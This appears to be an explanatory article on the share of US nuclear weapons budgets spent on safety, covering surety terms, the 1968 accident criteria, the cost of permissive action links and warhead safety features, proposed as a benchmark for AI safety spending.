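# The safety share of nuclear weapons budgets and its use as a benchmark for AI safety spending

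## What safety means for a nuclear weapon

Countries with nuclear weapons spend part of their weapons budgets on preventing those weapons from causing a catastrophe through an accident, a theft, a rogue crew or a false alarm. The US share depends heavily on what counts as safety, and estimates range from about 0.2% to about 32% of spending on warheads.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are building a technology that could cause a catastrophe, and they have to decide how much to spend on preventing one. Nuclear weapons are an older case with a long record of safety work, so the share of nuclear weapons budgets spent on safety might help guide AI budgets. That comparison depends on what "safety" means, and weapons engineers use the word in a narrower sense than most people do.

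### How a warhead works and who pays for it

A modern warhead usually has two stages. In the primary stage, a layer of conventional high explosive surrounds a core of fissile metal, normally plutonium, called the pit. Detonators set off the explosive so that the blast squeezes the pit evenly from all sides, and the compressed metal sustains a chain reaction. The energy of this nuclear explosion sets off the secondary stage. The secondary's materials include enriched uranium and lithium, going by *Weapons Activities*, the U.S. Department of Energy's budget request for 2027. An electrical system arms the weapon and fires the detonators at the right moment.

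Early American bombs kept the fissile core in a separate capsule, which the crew usually inserted during the flight. Without the capsule, a crash could set off the conventional explosive but could not produce a nuclear explosion. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) calls this control absolute for everything except deliberate human acts. It is an insider's history of the laboratory that engineers the electrical and safety systems of American warheads. In the mid-1950s designers began to seal the core inside the explosive at the factory, which made weapons easier to maintain and missile warheads practical. But all the ingredients of a nuclear explosion were now in one casing for the whole life of the weapon, so designers could only reduce the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion, not rule it out.

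Two parts of the US government pay for nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, designs, builds and dismantles the warheads. It pays for this work from its Weapons Activities account, for which it requested $27.44 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The Defense Department pays for the missiles, submarines, bombers and command systems. It also has custody of a warhead for most of the warhead's life, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the department's nuclear handbook. The department therefore pays for most of the guarding and handling.

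Safety spending is split between NNSA, which pays for a lock inside a warhead, and the Defense Department, which pays for the soldiers at the storage site and the communications link that carries the code. A percentage based on NNSA's warhead account alone therefore omits much of the safety work and most of the country's spending on nuclear forces. Safety spending is also hard to total within that account. Physical security has its own main heading ($1.31 billion in the 2027 request), but NNSA funds weapon safety within programs that mostly do other things.

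### Four ways to fail

The failure most people think of first is an accidental nuclear detonation, such as a weapon going off when a bomber crashes or a truck burns. This has never happened to an American weapon, although *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents. Preventing such a detonation is mainly the job of the engineers who design the warhead. They isolate the firing circuits from stray electricity and shape the primary so that an explosion starting at a single point, as it probably would in a crash, yields almost no nuclear energy.

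A weapon can pass that test and still do serious harm. If the conventional explosive goes off without a nuclear yield, it turns the plutonium into fine particles that people downwind can inhale. At Palomares in Spain in 1966, the explosive in two bombs detonated on impact after a mid-air collision, and the United States shipped away about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Two years later a bomber carrying four weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland and contaminated the sea ice. Less sensitive explosives reduce this danger, as do pits built to contain molten plutonium in a fire. Keeping weapons out of accidents also reduces it, and the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert right after Thule.

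Unauthorized use requires someone with bad intentions, such as a thief, a terrorist or a member of the crew. Guards, fences and personnel screening help prevent it, as does the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon. Coded locks on the weapon itself are a further barrier to anyone who gets past these measures.

The last failure is a mistaken launch by people who have the authority to order one. A president who wrongly believes that enemy missiles are on their way could order a retaliatory strike. The locks would open as designed, because the order would be genuine. Good warning sensors, dependable communications, and procedures that give the people in charge time to discover the error prevent this. These belong to nuclear command, control and communications, which the Defense Department largely funds.

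The four official surety standards in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) concern nuclear yield in accidents, deliberate arming or launch without proper orders, inadvertent arming or launch, and unauthorized access. They do not cover a launch that the President orders because of a false alarm, since an order from the President is by definition authorized. The department addresses command-and-control safety in a separate, classified directive. A total of "surety" spending based on official categories can therefore leave out money spent to prevent the failure that might kill the most people.

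### Five terms and their disputed edges

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing accidental nuclear detonation and accidental scattering of plutonium |
| Security | Protecting weapons and materials against theft, sabotage and seizure |
| Use control | Devices and procedures that block unauthorized use of a weapon while allowing authorized use |
| Reliability | The probability that a weapon works as designed when the President orders its use |
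| Surety | The umbrella word for safety, security and use control; some official uses add reliability |

Sources differ mainly on what "surety" means. The current version of the U.S. Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (August 2026) limits the term to safety, security and use control. The Department of Defense uses the same three in its handbook but acknowledges in a footnote that the nuclear community has no universally accepted definition. Its 2024 instruction also includes preventing any "degradation of weapon effectiveness", which is close to reliability. Air Force usage is broader still, and The Mobility Forum's *Safe, Secure, and Reliable* lists reliability as one of four pillars of surety. According to Stevens, Sandia National Laboratories also came to include reliability after it set up a surety center in 1991, though his own history centers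 on safety, security and use control.

How these terms are defined affects the share of the budget counted as surety. Much of NNSA's ordinary work, such as replacing aging parts and checking that old warheads still function, serves reliability. Including this work makes the surety share much larger, but excluding it leaves out some real safety work, because an inspection meant to check whether an old warhead works may find a hazard instead. Economists call such an expense a joint cost because it serves two purposes at once, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it between them.

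The U.S. Department of Defense defines safety as protecting weapons against risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness, time, and cost", so a limit on spending is part of the definition. Officials also do not use "prevent" in an absolute sense, and the Department of Energy acknowledges that nobody can guarantee complete prevention.

### Always and never

Under what insiders call the always/never rule, a nuclear weapon must always work when the President authorizes its use and must never detonate otherwise. Reliability serves the "always" half, safety and security serve the "never" half, and use control has to serve both. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) has requirements that protect against unauthorized use and others that help ensure authorized use.

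Reliability and safety conflict because engineers pursue them by opposite means. To make a weapon more reliable, they duplicate parts so that it still fires if one breaks. Stevens traces this practice to the 1940s, when bombs contained commercial components such as clock timers from household ovens. To make a weapon safer, engineers add barriers that must all open before it can fire, and each added barrier is another part that might stick shut when a genuine order is given.

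A dispute from the late 1950s is a simple example of the conflict between safety and reliability. Engineers at Sandia wanted to fit warheads on ballistic missiles with a switch that would close only when it sensed the conditions of a real flight, such as strong acceleration. A warhead in a burning truck would not undergo that acceleration, so its firing circuit would stay open. The Army objected that an additional switch would make the warheads less reliable (Weaver, *One in a Million, Given the Accident*). Both concerns were reasonable. If the switch failed to close one time in a thousand, the Army would lose one warhead in a thousand in a war, in exchange for protection against an accident that might never happen.

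The United States has set a stricter goal for preventing accidental nuclear detonations than for ensuring that weapons work when used. In the early 1950s, a joint committee set a reliability goal of no more than one failure per hundred uses, after judging the earlier goal of one in 50,000 needlessly severe. The accident goal that emerged in the following decade was no more than one nuclear detonation per million accidents. That limit is numerically 10,000 times stricter, although it applies to each accident and the reliability goal applies to each wartime use.

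### The design criteria of 1968

The accident figure took its lasting form on March 14, 1968, in a letter from Carl Walske, chairman of the committee that linked the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for warheads. Stevens prints the standard paragraphs that Walske issued for new bombs and warheads. Before launch, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation from component malfunctions must not exceed:

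- one in a billion per warhead lifetime in normal environments, meaning the storage, handling and operating conditions in which the weapon has to remain fully reliable;
- one in a million per exposure or accident in abnormal environments, such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike.

Walske set the limit at one in 10,000 for the time between launch and the final arming signal. According to Weaver, he also required that an explosion starting at a single point in the high explosive have less than a one in a million chance of setting off a nuclear detonation. The U.S. Department of Energy still imposes the two main limits and the single-point rule, and it sets the threshold for a nuclear detonation at the energy of four pounds of TNT.

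Walske chose these numbers partly for political reasons. Earlier requirements had put the limit at one in a million without a unit, and nobody could tell whether that meant per weapon, per year or per accident. If it meant per weapon, and the stockpile held about 10,000 weapons, the risk to the country came to

10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 10⁻², or one in a hundred.

No official could defend that risk in public. Sandia's engineers had always meant the one-in-a-million figure to apply to each accident, so Walske kept it for accidents and set a limit of one in a billion for everyday conditions. The same multiplication then gave 10⁻⁹ × 10⁴ = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000 over the lifetime of the stockpile, which seemed tolerable.

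Such numbers give designers a common target that they can divide among components. They do not measure how safe the arsenal is, partly because the accident criterion does not limit how many accidents happen. Thirty-two accidents, each involving one weapon that just meets the standard, carry a combined risk of about one in 31,000. An air force that crashes more bombers runs a higher risk with the same warheads.

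Nobody can check the one-in-a-million figure by experience. Weaver notes that accidents have been too few to support any statistically significant conclusion. By the usual statistical rule, 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation rule out, at 95% confidence, only a detonation rate above roughly 9% per accident. Even that bound is too favorable, because many of the early weapons had no core in place. Testing is not a practical alternative. Wolfgang estimates that verifying one in a million directly would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons themselves will ever need. The statistical rule gives an even higher requirement of about three million trials without a failure.

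Engineers combine safety subsystems to reach failure probabilities too low to demonstrate directly. They build two subsystems, each with a failure probability of one in a thousand, which they can come much closer to demonstrating. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and a third subsystem brings it to one in a billion. The calculation is wrong if the failures are not independent. If a single event, such as an unusually hot fire, has a one in 10,000 chance of defeating both subsystems, the true probability that both fail is at least a hundred times the calculated one, and tests on each subsystem would not reveal this.

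Walske wrote the criteria for malfunctioning components, so they do not cover theft or a president's mistaken order to use a weapon. Stevens argues that a probability would mean little for unauthorized use, because the risk depends on who is trying. The U.S. Department of Energy instead specifies how long use control equipment must delay an intruder, and it keeps the times secret. It also asks designers for features that reduce the danger of scattering plutonium, but it publishes no limit.

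One of Stevens's working principles is that a design earns no credit for being safer than the threshold requires, so cost, size and weight may decide between two designs that meet it. The U.S. Department of Energy is stricter about operations with nuclear explosives, treating its standards as a minimum and asking for further safeguards where practical. Neither approach reserves a fixed fraction of the budget for safety. Officials set a level of risk and spend whatever it costs to reach it, within the limits of money and military need.

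### Where internal safety spending stops

Internal safety spending is what a country pays to keep its own weapons from failing in any of the four ways above. Governments also spend heavily on other nuclear dangers. Arms control limits the number of weapons, and missile defense tries to stop weapons an enemy has launched. Nonproliferation keeps weapons and materials from reaching new countries or groups. NNSA requested $2.39 billion for this work for 2027, in an account separate from its warhead account. Environmental cleanup deals with contamination from weapons production.

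The comparison with AI is a reason not to count this spending, though one could argue for including it because some of it may well do more to prevent a nuclear catastrophe than any switch in a warhead. An AI developer's safety budget pays for making its own systems safe, and the nearest nuclear equivalent is the money spent on the safety of a country's own arsenal. Treaties and export controls correspond to government policy on AI, which no developer's budget covers.

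A few programs fall partly on each side of the boundary. Emergency teams that would deal with a damaged American weapon limit the harm from an accident, but the U.S. Department of Energy runs them outside its surety program. The Congressional Research Service lists nuclear emergency response and counterterrorism together at $686 million in the nonproliferation account, so emergency response falls outside the boundary.

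## Permissive action links and their cost

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Its only purpose is use control, so its whole cost can be counted as safety spending. It does not make the weapon more powerful or accurate, and it gives no protection in a crash or a fire. The price of the first PALs is known because the US government bought them separately, for weapons it had already deployed.

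### How the lock works

Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described an early version of permissive action links (PALs) in a May 1962 memo. Kennedy attached it to *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), the White House order that committed the country to buying PALs. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until the lock received a preset number. On bombs that could not easily take this device, technicians would put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a removable part that the bomb needs in order to arm. Units would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and eight-inch shells, in self-destructing safes.

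The plan included no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield missile that was among the hardest weapons to lock. It was also among the most exposed to capture, because troops might have carried it close to the front.

Later categories of PAL have longer codes and a limit on wrong entries. A thief who can try one code every ten seconds would need about 28 hours to try all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock. If the lock shuts down after ten wrong entries, the thief's chance of opening it falls to one in a thousand, and with six digits it falls to one in 100,000. Some later PALs also accept more than one code, so that a headquarters can release certain weapons and leave the others locked.

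A skilled thief would try to bypass the lock instead of guessing the code. Designers have tried to make that very hard, and the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) reports one designer's remark that bypassing a PAL should be like removing a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". Even so, according to Bruce Blair's *Mad Fiction* (2014), officials assess every PAL by how long it would take to defeat. Blair, who began this line of criticism, had served in a missile launch crew in the early 1970s and later studied nuclear command at Princeton. By his account, a PAL delays a thief, and guards or soldiers still have to recover the weapon before the thief defeats it.

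Wiesner listed four things a PAL might achieve, from the easiest to the hardest:

- stopping one deranged individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- stopping American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during a crisis or in combat;
- keeping a weapon useless after an organized group or a foreign power has seized it.

He thought existing safeguards already partly achieved the first. He believed the last was out of reach until engineers could build a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

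Permissive action links do not protect against a mistaken order from the president. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, as Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons*, and the weapons' unlock codes go out with the order even if it is mistaken.

### Weapons in allied hands

The original reason for the locks was distrust of allies. By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and American law required the weapons to stay in American custody. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the bases late that year. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled the trip at a closed committee hearing two years later (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He said that American custody was a token and that, for practical purposes, the allies had the weapons. He worried about sabotage and espionage in countries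 with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt", in which officers might seize the weapons.

Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, suggested an electronic lock with a master control in American hands. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission was also on the trip, and the commission's laboratories started work immediately. Sandia produced the prototype. In February 1961 the committee sent the new president, John F. Kennedy, a report that recommended electronic locks. In April Kennedy issued an order on protecting NATO's weapons in Europe against unauthorized use (number 36 in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*).

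Kennedy's order of June 1962 went well beyond what the committee had in mind. It covered all nuclear weapons in NATO commands or on their way there, whether for allied or American forces. It also told the Atomic Energy Commission to urgently research more advanced locks. In March 1963 the White House raised the program to the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

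### What the first locks cost

Wiesner had given Kennedy five options, with estimates from the Atomic Energy Commission. Kennedy chose the largest.

| Option | Weapons covered | Total cost ($ million) | Cost in fiscal 1963 ($ million) | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy; bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | 2.9 | 2.9 | June 1963 |
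| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | 8.1 | 7.8 | October 1963 |
| III | All weapons for allied forces | 10.2 | 8.7 | December 1963 |
| IV | Option III plus American forces' NATO weapons, except those based in Britain | 15.2 | 10.7 | March 1964 |
| V | Option IV plus American weapons based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | 23.4 | 10.7 | August 1964 |

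Locking every weapon meant for allied forces would have cost $10.2 million. Extending the program to American forces added $13.2 million, or 56% of the total.

Wiesner gave no count of the weapons, so the cost of each lock is uncertain. The average would be $11,700 if the program covered 2,000 weapons and $5,850 if it covered 4,000.

Wiesner also did not give total nuclear spending for fiscal 1963, so the locks' exact share can't be calculated from his figures, but it must have been well under 1%. For $10.7 million to be 1% of the year's nuclear spending, the total would have to be only $1.07 billion. The country was then buying Minuteman and Polaris missiles and keeping a bomber fleet on alert. The Pentagon had also budgeted about $1.2 billion, over several years, just to develop the Nike Zeus antimissile system.

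Comparing the program with a modern budget gives a similar impression. Its full cost was roughly $250 million in today's prices, about 0.9% of NNSA's 2027 request for its warhead account. The government expected to pay that cost only once, over about two years.

These figures somewhat understate the cost of use control. Wiesner left research on more advanced locks out of the $23.4 million because the Atomic Energy Commission already had money for it. He also left out the cost of the communications that would carry the codes to the weapons, and those communications turned out to matter a great deal to the generals.

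### Why the military objected

Wiesner told Kennedy that the cost was relatively small and that the president could decide the matter on policy alone. The objections that followed were not about money. By September 1962 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had started the campaign for the locks, was uneasy about the government's request for $23.3 million. Its members had wanted locks on weapons that allies might seize, but saw no need for them on American ships, where the weapons were entirely in American hands. Holifield feared that the locks would obstruct or delay the use of those weapons in a war. The committee also wanted some experience with the devices before the government put them on everything.

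General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed. He accepted that PALs were useful in some places but warned that a lock rushed into service could in effect disarm American forces. If a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, or if communications failed, troops at the front would have weapons they could not use.

This was a reasonable fear in 1962. Holifield mentioned a base that had relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Lemnitzer replied that a better network would be working within months.

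Wiesner had anticipated the objection. He wrote that the lock was too simple to make the weapon less reliable, and that getting the combination to the troops was a problem of communication and management. In an emergency, headquarters could give the combination to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness that existed before the locks. That reassured people who worried about readiness, but it gave up much of the protection, because the lock can't stop an officer who has the combination, or anyone who can force the officer to reveal it. How much a PAL protects depends on how far from the weapon the combination is kept, and commanders will keep it far away only if they trust their communications. The lock was cheap, but making full use of it required a dependable communications network, which is expensive and serves many other purposes.

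### The dispute over eight zeros

The lock on the Air Force's Minuteman missiles, which sat in underground silos in the United States, acted on the missile rather than the warhead. A crew had to "enable" its missiles from a panel in its underground control center before they would respond to a launch command. The White House considered coded control of these missiles early. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists an August 1963 memorandum titled "Permissive Link for Minuteman".

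In 2004 Blair alleged that the Air Force had set this lock's code to eight zeros and left it there until 1977, because it worried more about delays to a wartime launch than about an unauthorized launch. The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. The military replied that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

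Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The Minuteman manual in effect in June 1973 pictures the panel with its eight thumbwheels at zero and gives 00000000 as their normal setting. The normal setting alone does not establish what was used for a launch, but the launch checklist in the same manual has no step for dialing in anything else. The crew member turned a switch to "enable". The March 1978 manual, written for a new panel, includes a step for inserting an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair adds that the picture the Air Force sent to Congress was of the newer panel.

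Blair's strongest evidence is a passage he quotes from the official 1977 history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. The command wanted to end the control centers' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them and sending it with the launch order instead. So by the command's own account, crews had everything they needed to launch before the change. Perhaps the Air Force did not regard a row of zeros as a code, which would make its denial true in a narrow sense. But Blair is right that the panel did nothing to stop a crew from launching without orders, which is what matters for safety. The crew still had to defeat other safeguards, such as the two-person rule.

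According to Blair, the change in 1977 came about because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers. The remaining officers would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one member of each two-person crew sleep during a shift. That weakened the two-person rule, and the command needed a technical safeguard to make up for it. The new panels were one of the more important improvements in the control of American missiles. An accountant could list them as safety spending, but the project as a whole was supposed to reduce the budget.

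Spending is a poor measure of protection in a case like this. The government paid for a panel with eight thumbwheels whether or not the crew knew the setting, but its protection depended on that setting. Similarly, Blair reports that bombs in storage had working PALs, but that crews zeroed them out when they loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft and relied instead on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay. A thief who reached a bomb on an alert aircraft would therefore not have faced a lock on the bomb itself.

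The NATO program, by contrast, put a barrier between thousands of soldiers and the weapons they were guarding, at a cost of well under 1% of a year's nuclear spending. The cost of the two programs alone would not show which one had worked.

### Submarines and the British exception

The Navy was the last service to accept outside codes for its missiles. Through the Cold War it relied on procedures that required several officers on a submarine to act together. It argued that a submarine at sea was safe from thieves and allies, and that a crew might have trouble receiving a code when it most needed one. The Navy finally changed its system in the 1990s so that the crew needed a code from shore to get a key for firing the missiles.

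Today the lock on the warhead of a land-based or submarine missile protects the weapon mainly in storage and during transport. Technicians open the lock before they mount the warhead on the missile, according to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020). After that, the barrier is the unlock code that arrives with a launch order. A crew compares codes in the order with codes in its safe. On a submarine, two senior officers also have to take the firing key from another safe.

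These codes work best before a war begins. If the president orders a small strike, a selective code can unlock only certain missiles. But a president who expects to lose contact with the military might also send a universal code, which unlocks every missile, so that commanders can respond if the war spreads. Launch crews and command posts could then fire again without another order from the president. If the fighting stopped, the missiles would stay unlocked until the National Security Agency, which makes the codes, issued new ones and couriers delivered them. Blair and colleagues write that this often takes a full day at a missile base. A submarine might first need days or weeks to return to port. They conclude that no system can both prevent every unauthorized launch and give commanders all the flexibility they would want in a nuclear war.

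The Navy changed its procedures to deal with a different danger, a false launch order. In the 1990s, Blair reports, Pentagon investigators found that hackers could take over a radio transmitter that the Navy used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy revised its rules so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected order. The Air Force's missile crews did not get the same rule, because they might lose their missiles in a surprise attack if they delayed. Such rules cost very little compared with a submarine and would hardly appear in a budget.

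Britain went much further in relying on people. Until the Royal Air Force retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998, crews armed them by turning a cylindrical key like the key to a bicycle lock. British submarines can still launch their missiles without a code from shore. Officers on board must verify the order and act together, and the Navy trusts them to do so.

Neither Britain nor the United States has ever had an unauthorized nuclear detonation, so the record alone does not show that Britain was reckless or that the American locks were unnecessary. Britain had at most a few hundred weapons and did not hand them to foreign armies to deliver. The United States had thousands in Europe, many of them on bases where allied soldiers greatly outnumbered the Americans with custody. Locks were therefore worth more to the Americans, and Britain could use less hardware and spend less. Britain's lower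 spending does not mean that its officials cared less about unauthorized use.

### Codes today

The codes need constant upkeep. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the NSA and U.S. Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, supply the codes that enable and launch Minuteman missiles. NNSA is responsible for the equipment that manages codes for the weapons themselves, and its current system is due for replacement.

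The Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes money to develop and deploy a next-generation Code Management System that meets NSA requirements. The NSA has been moving national security systems to encryption that a future quantum computer could not break, so the new system will probably have to use such encryption.

The cost of the code system is hard to isolate because the department includes it in a $108.0 million increase for work that serves several types of weapon. The increase also pays for the upkeep of other surety equipment, more inspections of stockpiled weapons and digital engineering tools. Even if all of it went to the code system, it would be 0.4% of the 2027 warhead request.

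Locks in new warheads are even harder to price because there is no separate bill like the one for $23.4 million. The Department of Energy expects the W87-1, a warhead for the Air Force's next land-based missile, to have better safety, security and use control than the warhead it replaces. Engineers design these features together with the rest of the weapon, and a single program budget covers them all. This approach makes for a better lock, and Wiesner recommended it in 1962, when he urged the government to build an electronic lock into the circuitry of every future weapon.

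## Warhead design against accidental detonation

An accident can set off the conventional explosive around a warhead's core by sending stray electricity to the detonators or by exposing the explosive itself to heat or impact. Stray electricity is more dangerous because the detonators would fire together and the explosive would squeeze the core evenly, as in a deliberate nuclear detonation. Heat or impact usually starts the explosion in one place, which blows the core apart and scatters plutonium. American designers developed separate defenses against these two dangers, partly in response to accidents.

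### The accident record

The Department of Defense's official list, *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, briefly describes the 32 accidents. The Air Force had already released accounts of 26 of them in 1977. None of the accidents produced even a partial nuclear detonation. Reese, who catalogued the accidents for a military course on the medical effects of nuclear weapons, adds that only the crashes at Palomares and Thule spread nuclear material widely.

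The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate controls had to operate before a bomb could explode. The best-known near miss came three years later, early in 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of several megatons. Both bombs were set to "safe". Engineers at Sandia studied the wreckage, and the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes their findings.

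The breakup pulled the safety pins out of the first bomb, much as a deliberate release would have. Its generator could then supply power, its parachute opened, and it went through several of the steps toward detonation. It did not explode because its arming switch was still in the "safe" position. The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's electrical contacts.

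Parker Jones of Sandia later wrote in a memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports that, by his count, three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed. According to Wellerstein's *The Final Switch* (2013), Jones wrote the memo to correct a popular account of the crash that had overstated the bomb's yield, among other errors.

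The last barrier at Goldsboro held as its designers intended, but this is weak evidence that the system worked, because the barriers were not independent. If four independent barriers each had a one in ten chance of failing, exactly three would fail in only about one accident in 280. At Goldsboro a single event defeated three barriers because it moved the parts of the bomb as a real bombing run would. The second bomb showed that a crash could move the remaining switch too. The Air Force was already removing the lanyards that had pulled out the pins, and Sandia's analysts urged it to hurry.

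The 1966 collision over Palomares killed seven airmen and cost an estimated $120 million. One of the bombs lay in the Mediterranean for several months before the Navy recovered it. As a precaution against surprise attack, the Strategic Air Command also kept a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs above an American radar station near Thule, Greenland, around the clock, so that the crew could tell headquarters what had happened if the station went silent. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed, killing one crew member, and all four bombs broke up. According to the Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen, searchers never found a uranium part from the second stage of one of them.

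### Four defenses inside the warhead

One-point safety, the single-point rule in Walske's 1968 criteria, is the oldest of the main defenses. Designers meet its one-in-a-million limit by shaping the primary so that it works only when the blast closes in from all sides. A blast that starts on one side breaks up the plutonium instead of compressing it. This design protects against a nuclear explosion when a crash, a bullet or a fire sets off the explosive, but it doesn't stop the plutonium from scattering.

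The rule also requires the design to be safe without a mechanical device that blocks a nuclear explosion until someone arms the weapon. In *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder (1991) pointed out a weakness in this requirement. Kidder, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of warheads, had graded every American warhead at the request of three senators. He noted that a one-point safe warhead can still produce a large yield if its explosive goes off near several detonators at almost the same moment. A mechanical device protects against that as well, so a warhead that passes the one-point test without such a device could be less safe than one that fails the test but has the device.

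Designers also cannot be sure that a warhead passes, because they rely heavily on computer models of the explosion. Until the late 1980s these models were two-dimensional. Three-dimensional calculations then showed that some warheads had a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation than the laboratories had believed. This finding appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University.

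Engineers protect a warhead from stray electricity by isolating its firing circuits. Sandia developed the modern version of this design in 1972, and the Air Force's B61-5 bomb was the first to have it, in 1977. The parts needed to fire the detonators sit behind barriers that keep out electrical energy. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a specific coded signal from an operator, and the other closes when it senses motion characteristic of a real flight, such as a particular trajectory or spin. Each should keep power out in an accident at least 999 times in 1,000, so two independent links meet the one-in-a-million standard.

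A very hot fire might eventually destroy the strong links or the barriers. Engineers therefore add a weak link, a part such as a capacitor that the weapon needs in order to work and that fails early in a fire. If the weak link fails at a lower temperature than the strong links, the weapon becomes inoperable before its barriers fail.

These links would have made Goldsboro much less dangerous. A fall from a disintegrating bomber might be enough like a real drop to close the motion-sensitive switch, but nobody on board would have sent the coded signal. But isolation can't help when heat or impact sets off the explosive directly.

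Insensitive high explosive reduces that danger. According to the Drell panel, an impact at about 100 miles per hour can detonate ordinary explosive, while the insensitive kind needs an impact at 1,200 to 1,300 miles per hour. It also withstands more than four times as much shock pressure. A plane crash will probably detonate a bomb full of ordinary explosive but not one full of the insensitive kind.

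Insensitive explosive makes a warhead heavier because it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive. A designer needs about one and a half times as much of it to get the same push. A bomb carried by an aircraft usually has room for the extra explosive, but a 155-millimeter artillery shell has very little.

A fire-resistant pit encloses the plutonium in a metal shell that can survive an aircraft fuel fire, at around 1,000°C, for several hours. The plutonium may melt, but it stays inside. The shell may fail in burning missile propellant, which is much hotter, and it cannot contain the plutonium if the surrounding explosive detonates. It therefore adds little safety unless the warhead also uses insensitive explosive. Preventing a detonation of the explosive also has a larger benefit than containing plutonium in a fire, since the panel estimates that a detonation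 contaminates about 100 square kilometers, compared with about one for a fire that releases plutonium.

A more drastic defense would be to keep the plutonium separate from the explosive until the weapon is armed. This would restore the nearly absolute protection of early bombs, which had removable cores. According to Kidder, no warhead in the stockpile used this approach, but the panel urged the laboratories to study it, even if it added some weight or made the weapon somewhat less reliable.

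### Slow retrofits

Engineers had developed most of these defenses by the late 1970s, but thousands of older weapons remained in service without them. In the mid-1970s, Sandia reviewed the whole stockpile and found that nobody could predict how the weapons would behave in certain accidents, and engineers could not calculate how unsafe a particular weapon was.

Senior officials decided against replacing all the weapons. Since no accidental nuclear detonation had ever occurred, they thought they could commission more studies and wait for better weapons. Sandia's experts thought this was too relaxed, so they listed weapons to retire or modify and marked four as urgent: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules antiaircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979. According to the National Security Archive, the changes that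 followed made the stockpile safer, but a Sandia history completed several years later still listed the same four weapons as a concern.

A presidential task group complained in 1985 that the government had known since 1973 how to make the stockpile safer but had not started modifying weapons until 1984. The Drell panel called the isolation of firing circuits "relatively simple and inexpensive", so cost does not explain the delay very well. The modifications had to come out of a limited budget that gave priority to producing new weapons. Managers also had little reason to fix an old weapon they expected to replace soon, but the replacement was often late. At the beginning of 1990, only 52% of the stockpile had modern electrical isolation and 25% had insensitive explosive.

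Experts had raised concerns about the warhead of the SRAM-A, a short-range missile for bombers, since 1974, but the missile stayed on alert bombers until 1990. These bombers sat beside active runways, where another aircraft might crash into them, and crews regularly started the engines for practice. A fire could have scattered plutonium or even caused a nuclear detonation. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had the missiles removed from the bombers in June 1990, after the problem had become public.

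Kidder graded 31 types and versions of warhead in late 1991, including many that the government was already retiring. Only three had electrical isolation, insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit, and twelve had none of these features. The B28 and B53, which Sandia had marked as urgent more than a decade earlier, had received only partial electrical isolation.

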